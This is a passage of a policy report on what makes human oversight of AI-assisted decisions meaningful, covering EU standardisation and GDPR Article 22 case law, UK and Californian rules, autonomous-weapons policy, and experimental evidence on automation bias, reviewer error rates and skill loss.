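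The Commission cites a survey within JTC 21 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That figure may be closer to the campaigners' count than it looks, since their count would also show a majority outside industry if as few as seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's code of conduct protects participants' identities and affiliations. Even the Commission says it can see only which national body appointed each expert.

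The Commission also defends the companies' role because drafting requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. It adds that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. To balance the companies, the EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. The European trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, including those for AI.

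In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that drafts have no legal effect until they are cited, and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Standards bodies sell their documents, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for the oversight draft. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter to the Commission that the court did not decide whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

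Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review before approval was meaningful. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The minutes and names remain confidential unless CEN and CENELEC change their practice or a court orders disclosure.

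### Checking procedures or testing people

A standard written openly by a balanced committee could still measure the wrong thing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists, which are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments on real overseers, which are expensive and depend on the setting. One such experiment would give recruiters deliberately wrong scores.

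The Commission's criteria make such experiments harder to write into a standard. Two groups of recruiters will not catch exactly the same errors, so a test that depends on them may not seem reproducible. The criterion that requirements must concern the product is also hard to reconcile with any test of human skill, and perhaps with the draft's clause on the competence of biometric reviewers.

Neither difficulty rules out a performance test. A standard could fix the procedure, including the number of planted errors, the recruiters' experience and the time they have for each CV, and require enough participants for a stable average. To separate the product's effect from the recruiters' skill, the supplier could have comparable groups of recruiters work with and without the oversight features and compare how many errors each group catches.

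## Decisions that the law reserves for a person

The AI Act requires that someone be able to step in. Other rules go further and forbid a machine from making certain decisions alone, such as refusing a loan, denying medical treatment or launching a nuclear weapon. Their shared weakness is that an employee can approve whatever the software recommends, so courts and regulators have had to work out what shows that a person really made the decision.

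### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice said the article applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The court treats this right as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person affected never complains.

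A company may leave the decision to software in only three cases: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. In each case she must be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The company must also tell her that it makes automated decisions and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

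Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that human review can happen at two points. If no exception applies, someone must review each case before the decision is made. If an exception applies, someone must review the decision afterwards when the person affected asks. The later review reaches only people who know they can request it and make the effort to do so.

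Europe's data protection authorities warn in their guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", as quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). According to Levitina, the guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers information besides the software's output. A bank clerk who can see only a score would not meet the last requirement.

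Levitina objects that the GDPR sets no standard for the quality of the reviewer's work. A company that believes, or pretends, that its staff make the decisions may conclude that it need not tell anyone about the software. The people affected then have no reason to suspect a breach. Levitina would require companies to disclose their use of the software in every case, and how much of each decision their staff make.

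### When a credit score is itself a decision

The CJEU's case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how its methods worked, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

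The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score could itself be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The decision also had to have a significant effect, and the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played the determining role, SCHUFA had made a decision about OQ when it calculated the score, even though a bank employee might have signed the refusal.

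The court also wanted to close a gap that arises when two companies split the work. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ. The bank might have to, but it would generally not have the information.

Under the ruling, an agency can still produce credit scores that have this effect, but only if one of the three exceptions applies. German law has a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough, because it regulates the use of a score and not its creation. The CJEU added that any national law authorising such decisions must also respect the GDPR's general principles.

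Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved. That makes the judgment useful as a test of whether a person decided, because an investigator can count how often lenders depart from the score. The officers at the Zhejiang lender would probably pass, since they often overruled the model. But the count can mislead, because careful officers with a very accurate score would also seldom depart from it, and a bank could improve its figure by ordering staff to approve a few low-scoring applicants at random. An investigator would also want to know what the officers read and why they disagreed with the score.

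### The proposal to amend Article 22

The EU has not amended Article 22, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. These changes are separate from the part that postponed the AI Act's duties. At present, a borrower can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan contract if a loan officer could make the decision. The proposal would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

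Governments were less enthusiastic about the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found that an early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations over the final text can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

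### The looser British rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, an organisation may let software make most significant decisions alone if it tells the person about the decision and enables her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act keeps a prohibition with exceptions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. An online lender in Manchester that uses no sensitive data can therefore let its software refuse applicants without qualifying for any of the exceptions that a lender in Munich would need.

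The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to specify whether a person's quick approval counts.

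The test is much weaker for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The rule would therefore not cover a decision if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at the file.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, has examined how employers use automated hiring tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* cites evidence suggesting that the tools did more than support decisions, because managers with many applications concentrated on the high scorers and were unlikely to review the rest. Most employers thought that their tools only supported decisions, since managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose whom to take forward.

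In the ICO's example, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green and shows their answers to its questions. The manager was trained to review every score, but he starts with the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one. A person may have made the decision about a green candidate for the same job.

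This test depends on what happened to each candidate, so an employer's written procedure cannot establish whether it was met. The ICO asks whether a person could exercise real influence before the decision took effect and had the authority, discretion and competence to change it. It does not count experts' design of the scoring model as human involvement, because they did that work long before anyone applied. Employers must either have a person properly review every candidate or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the required safeguards.

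Under these provisions, an applicant rejected by software alone has a right to information and to contest the rejection. Oddly, she has neither right if a manager rejected her after giving real thought to a misleading score. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) notes that the safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI materially influences the outcome.

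For decisions by public authorities, Huq looks for a remedy in a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan to replace them. He thought the council could not select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords found that he had not adequately checked whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help. English law has since required officials to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need for a decision.

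Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should also have to inquire into the system's suitability and reliability. Before using a tool's ranking, for example, a housing officer might have to find out whether anyone had tested the tool on disabled applicants. A record of that inquiry would be better evidence of a human decision than a signature. But courts intervene only when no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. Paul Craig, a legal scholar whom Huq discusses, questions whether such a lenient standard is enough when AI is involved. The duty also wouldn't help someone turned down by a private employer.

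### What Parliament's committee said

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law on AI "patchy and confused". Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports that the committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop of an automated decision does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee believes a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output.

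The committee's test is harder to meet than the ICO's. A manager who reads every answer and has full authority to overrule the score might satisfy the ICO, but if he sees the score first, it may have influenced what he notices. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on his judgement in the time available.

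*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations, including a dedicated AI bill and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Organisations would also have to state when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and explain what they use it for. The applicant whose manager trusted a misleading score would then at least learn that the score existed. The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

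### Medical necessity in California

American lawmakers have tried many ways to require a human decision. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found bills that prohibit businesses from "solely relying" on AI, bills that require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, and others that call for "review", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". California's rule for health insurers more exactly specifies the decision, the qualifications of the person who must make it, and what that person must consider.

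California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025 and applies when an insurer reviews whether treatment is medically necessary. Suppose a doctor asks for ten more days of rehabilitation for a stroke patient, and the insurer's software predicts that patients like her usually go home after four. The software may not deny, delay or modify the treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional, who is competent in the clinical issues involved can decide that the extra days are unnecessary, which might rule out a dermatologist with no experience of stroke care.

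The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and her individual circumstances. The software must also use such information, and cannot rely solely on data about a group of patients. A prediction based only on how long other stroke patients stayed would break the law even if a physician approved it. The insurer must let state regulators inspect the tool and must periodically review its performance.

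Two older requirements in California's insurance law make the human decision easier to check. An insurer that refuses a request must give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. Insurers must also decide within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. The deadlines protect patients from delay but put pressure on a reviewer with a long queue.

A doctor can sign a refusal without properly reviewing the claim. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. Licensed doctors had signed those refusals, so a rule that required only a doctor's signature would not have prevented them. California's statute sets no minimum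 review time, but nobody can consider a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds, so an insurer's logs could be evidence of a breach.

The law has a large gap that California cannot close. Many big American employers pay for their workers' health care themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

### Autonomous weapons and "human judgment"

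Much of the legal debate about human oversight started with weapons (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025, *Better together?*). In 2021 the European Parliament adopted a report stressing that people must always be able to exert meaningful control over AI-enabled weapons. Governments that build such weapons have chosen more flexible language.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits these weapons but requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

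The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the appropriate level of human judgement can vary between weapons and situations, and that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon. For example, a commander might send a drone to search a stretch of desert for two hours and destroy any mobile radar it finds. She chooses the area, duration and type of target, and the drone selects the vehicle to hit. If she has good reason to think that only enemy radars are there, she could be exercising appropriate judgement even though nobody approves the individual strike. In the terms used for lending, her role looks more like setting limits in advance than deciding a case.

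The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions and train its operators to understand what it can and cannot do.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the military fields the weapon, the same officials must agree, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised defences that protect bases and ships from incoming missiles too fast or too numerous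 for people to handle one at a time. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need, but a legal review is still required.

Outsiders have little evidence to judge whether this works. The best proof that the commander decided would be her orders, what she knew about the area, and test results showing that the drone could tell a radar from a lorry, but most such records are secret. Congress has required the department to report on its approvals and waivers. These reports show whether officials followed the procedure but contain little about any particular strike. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army major, argues in *The End of the Loop* that the department should adopt meaningful human control of AI.

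### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can try to set a stricter limit by contract. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, but Anthropic prohibited their use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which would have removed both limits.

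Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use AI in the ways Anthropic feared, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

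OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week. Under the wording OpenAI published, the department will not use the company's systems to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator to approve each target, so this clause appears to permit some uses that Anthropic's would have ruled out. OpenAI argued that its contract locks in the policies in force at signing, and that running its models only in the cloud, with its own cleared staff involved, adds protection.

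Under both approaches, the supplier would find it hard to prove that a person made the decision. A company that sells a model for secret work may not learn how a target was chosen. It could design the software to require an operator's confirmation, but it could not tell from a record of that confirmation whether the operator had looked at anything except the model's recommendation.

### The UN talks

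No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group's drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that combines the American preference for judgement with other countries' demand for control.

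The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Support is much wider in the UN General Assembly, where 166 countries voted in December 2024 for further talks on the subject and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. But Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a treaty negotiated without the main military powers would not bind them.

Even a treaty that all of them signed would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same drone may wait for an operator's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. An inspector who saw the drone in one mode could not be sure that the army would use that mode in a war.

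### Nuclear weapons and the Shenzhen talks

The United States and China have a joint written position on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Biden met President Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that both leaders had affirmed this need. The commitment is political, with no inspections or penalties.

It also covers little besides the final decision. AI could still interpret radar signals, estimate whether an attack was under way and recommend a response to a president with only minutes to choose. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. That addresses the danger that a president makes the choice personally but bases it on a false alarm nobody has checked.

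Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, a rule that would cover far more than nuclear weapons. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and the Chinese account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke.

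Because there is no text, neither government has committed to a definition of "involved". American officials could say that the commander who sent a drone to hunt for radars was involved because she chose the area and the type of target. Chinese officials could say the same of an officer who switched on an air defence system a week before it fired.

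## How well human overseers catch errors

Rules that require a person to review an AI system's decisions assume that the person will notice when the system is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong and recording whether they follow it. Some people follow bad advice (automation bias), and others reject good advice (algorithm aversion). Lawmakers have mostly worried about automation bias, but the European Commission's own researchers reported algorithm aversion when they tested professionals in hiring and lending.

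### The European Commission's experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) examines whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated, and whether they would worsen the results of one that didn't.

The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. These people added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to imitate work. Each also received 100 units of experimental money to imitate borrowing, which an investment turned into 300, and then chose how much to return. On average they completed 61 sums and returned 108 units.

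The team then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used an applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Leaving them out lowered accuracy from just over 91 percent to 84.5 percent, though both figures may be too high because the team did not check the models on separate data. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

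In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The advice graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose did well. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, a warning that few real recruiters get from a supplier.

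The professionals were equally likely to follow fair and discriminatory advice, and followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, slightly above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but those with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

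This weak influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women, although 51 percent of them had said they preferred male applicants. Women's advantage disappeared with the fair model and became a disadvantage with the generic model, which also put Italians at a disadvantage. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination. The professionals probably reduced the effect of the generic model's preference for men, since a model choosing alone would have applied it in every pair. But they reduced the effect of the fair model's advice just as much. They did not disagree with the system more often when it was wrong, which an overseer must do to reduce discrimination without losing the system's benefits.

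In the experiment, personal preferences had the same influence on people's choices whether they had a fair model, a generic model or none. This did not bear out the worry that a biased manager could treat a fair model's grades as a neutral baseline and then adjust them to suit his prejudices more precisely than before.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals help explain the results. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They would let AI analyse data but doubted it could grade an interview. They also complained that nobody told them whether their choices had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases,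 and monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions instead of relying on individual overseers.

The experiment was a limited test of real hiring. Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job, the professionals earned only about €4 to €6, and no rejected applicant could complain or sue. A real recruiter might take more care with a tool she knew to be discriminatory, or less if her manager wanted the vacancy filled quickly.

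### Automation bias among doctors and cadets

Radiologists are useful subjects for these experiments because researchers can establish the correct reading of each scan beforehand. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

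| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows how strongly a trusted suggestion can sway specialists away from an answer they would probably have reached themselves. The figures do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes in a hospital, because the suggestions did not come from a real AI system and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

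A false "all clear" from AI may be especially harmful. In a pilot study by Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell by 32 percentage points when AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was normal. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, their eyes also fixed on the images less often, which suggests that the advice affected where they looked as well as what they concluded.

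In the 2023 knee-scan experiment that Bauer cites, clinicians diagnosed 200 ligaments with and without AI, so the researchers could separate the mistakes that the AI corrected from those it caused. They attributed 45.5 percent of errors to automation bias, but the share could be that high even if AI made the clinicians much more accurate overall. For example, if AI cut a group's errors from 100 to 44, and 20 of those 44 came from following bad advice, automation bias would account for 45.5 percent of the remaining errors.

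The evidence that explanations from an AI system help people catch its errors is weak. In another 2023 experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, adding explanations raised it only to 63.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Explanations may even make things worse. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and then with added heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 percent of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. The article's title refers to AI making the error "more persuasive".

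Automation bias also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of extra effort is another reason not to make recruiters justify every override if they never have to justify accepting the AI's suggestion.

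How well overseers catch errors also depends on whom an organisation chooses. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for the cadets. Both rates are far below those in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The 2026 experiment also tested only whether people acted on wrong advice. Overseers can also fail to act because the system raised no alarm, which is the greater danger when they are watching a system that works by itself.

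In most of these experiments, the advice was a score, a label or a category, but current systems can argue for a recommendation in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

### When review lowers the error rate

Even an overseer who catches most errors can make a system less accurate. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and catches 60 percent of the errors, so 20 remain. She also overturns 4 percent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 38 new errors. The total rises from 50 to 58 because fewer than half of her 68 changes were right.

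The general condition is simple. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If an AI system gets 5 percent of its decisions wrong, a human reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The reviewer in the example is only 15 times as likely, so she introduces more errors than she corrects.

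The same reviewer would improve the results of a worse system. If it made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, she would correct 60 and add 36, leaving 76. If it made only ten, she would correct six and add about 40, leaving more than 40. She breaks even when the system's error rate is 6.25 percent. As a system improves, its overseers therefore have to become more accurate to avoid adding more errors than they correct.

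Some errors matter more than others, so counting them is not always enough. Wrongly refusing a disabled person's benefit may do far more harm than wrongly paying someone for a month. In the example, review would still be worthwhile if each error the reviewer corrected did at least 1.3 times as much harm as each one she introduced. A hospital might accept many unnecessary follow-up scans to find one more cancer.

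The best-known survey of the evidence, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. According to *Humanwashing*, the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and the gains were in tasks that involved creating something. The combination also did better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate.

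A combination can be less accurate than the AI alone and still more accurate than the person alone, so this result does not mean that AI made people worse at their work. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool should compare doctors who use it with unaided doctors. If a government is deciding whether to require a reviewer for an automated system, it should compare the system with and without review, and the survey gives more reason to doubt that the reviewer helps. The survey's experiments are also more than three years old, and AI has since become more accurate at many tasks, which makes it harder for a reviewer to improve the results.

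*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* disputes the pessimistic reading. It reanalyses the same research, which it counts as 74 studies, and finds that most experiments never told people whether their decisions had been right. The experiments that did had better results, though this finding is tentative. AI explanations were associated with better combined human–AI performance when people also got this feedback, and with worse performance when they did not. Someone who sees an explanation but never learns the outcome cannot tell whether such explanations are reliable. Because the comparison was between different experiments, other differences between them may explain the results, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

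Organisations can also choose which cases a person sees. Suppose the benefits system could identify its 100 least certain decisions, and these contained 30 of its 50 errors. If the reviewer checked only these and was as accurate as before, she would correct 18 errors and introduce about three new ones. The total would fall to about 35, and she would do a tenth of the work.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more formal version of this approach. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the set. The weakness of any such scheme is that no one will see the errors the system makes with high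 confidence.

### Loss of skill

Overseers also have to stay good at the work they oversee. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 paper by researchers in Poland, compared colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) that 19 doctors performed before and after their hospitals introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths. The doctors did all 1,443 of these examinations without the AI. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

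These doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth, and AI may have caused the fall. But the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could also have contributed.

Evidence on beginners points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than doctors who had trained conventionally. Both results could be true, because a beginner may learn from a system that points out what she has missed, while an experienced doctor may search less carefully when a system is also searching. But the study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain its result.

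Loss of skill would be most serious where a rule expects people to take over when an AI system fails. A doctor who has used AI for five years might do well with it but, when it breaks down, do worse than doctors did before AI was introduced. To maintain doctors' skills, hospitals could have them do some examinations without AI and track their detection rates, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. Some patients would then get slower or less accurate examinations.

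### Green's and Elish's objections

Requiring human oversight might do harm if overseers often fail to catch errors. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made this argument in 2022 after analysing 41 policy documents from around the world. He found that the policies relied on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence did not support.

Green's more serious charge is that such rules make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. An agency that wants a risk-scoring tool with a poor record can promise that an official will make the final decision, when it might otherwise have to prove that the tool is good enough. *Humanwashing* quotes Green's claim that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". They also let the agency blame the official when something goes wrong.

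Durham police in England used a tool called HART from 2017 to estimate how likely suspects were to reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS notes that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and protect people accordingly. An agency would then gain less by adding an official whose approval changes little.

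Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, but it would also delay tools that improve on officials' own decisions, which are often biased and inconsistent, and that delay would harm some people.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest person, who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes, but Elish also draws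 attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator, who had been watching her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but Uber had relied on one person to keep the test safe by doing a monotonous job that research on attention suggests people do badly.

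Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer can reduce risk only if she has the power to change what happens, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions, and wants to do the job properly. The first three are also conditions for moral responsibility, so an organisation that gives its overseer no real power or information has neither effective oversight nor a good reason to blame her. On their account, she also lacks the necessary self-control if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help but wander.

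### What helps, and how to test it

Overseers sometimes catch errors. The Parliament Magazine mentions people who took control when their self-driving car was heading into danger, and child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. In Michigan, reviewers seem to have prevented many false accusations of fraud. Reviewers probably help most when they have information the system lacks. A social worker can get such information from a telephone call, but a radiologist who only looks at the image the AI analyzed has none.

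Green's argument also depends on what an agency would do without a rule requiring human oversight. If the agency would drop a bad tool, the rule does harm by making the tool acceptable. If the agency would run the tool without an overseer, as Michigan did, even a mediocre overseer could spare many people a false accusation.

The usual remedies are training, time and authority. Sterz and colleagues report that training and showing the system's confidence in its answers can help, but not consistently. Time matters because the usual pressures on clinicians are likely to make automation bias worse, as the cardiologist Rohan Khera and colleagues wrote in an editorial on the Jabbour experiment. The EDPS points out that operators who have the authority to override a system may still decide not to, because they fear what will happen if it later proves right. An employer could reduce this fear by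 judging an override on what the operator knew at the time.

None of these measures guarantees that a particular overseer will catch errors, so an organisation has to test each one. It can do this by planting errors, as researchers do in experiments. For instance, in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans, half of which contained at least one false finding by a commercial AI product. Airport security does something similar in daily work, using software that adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a hospital or benefits office, someone would have to make sure that a planted error never reached a patient or claimant.

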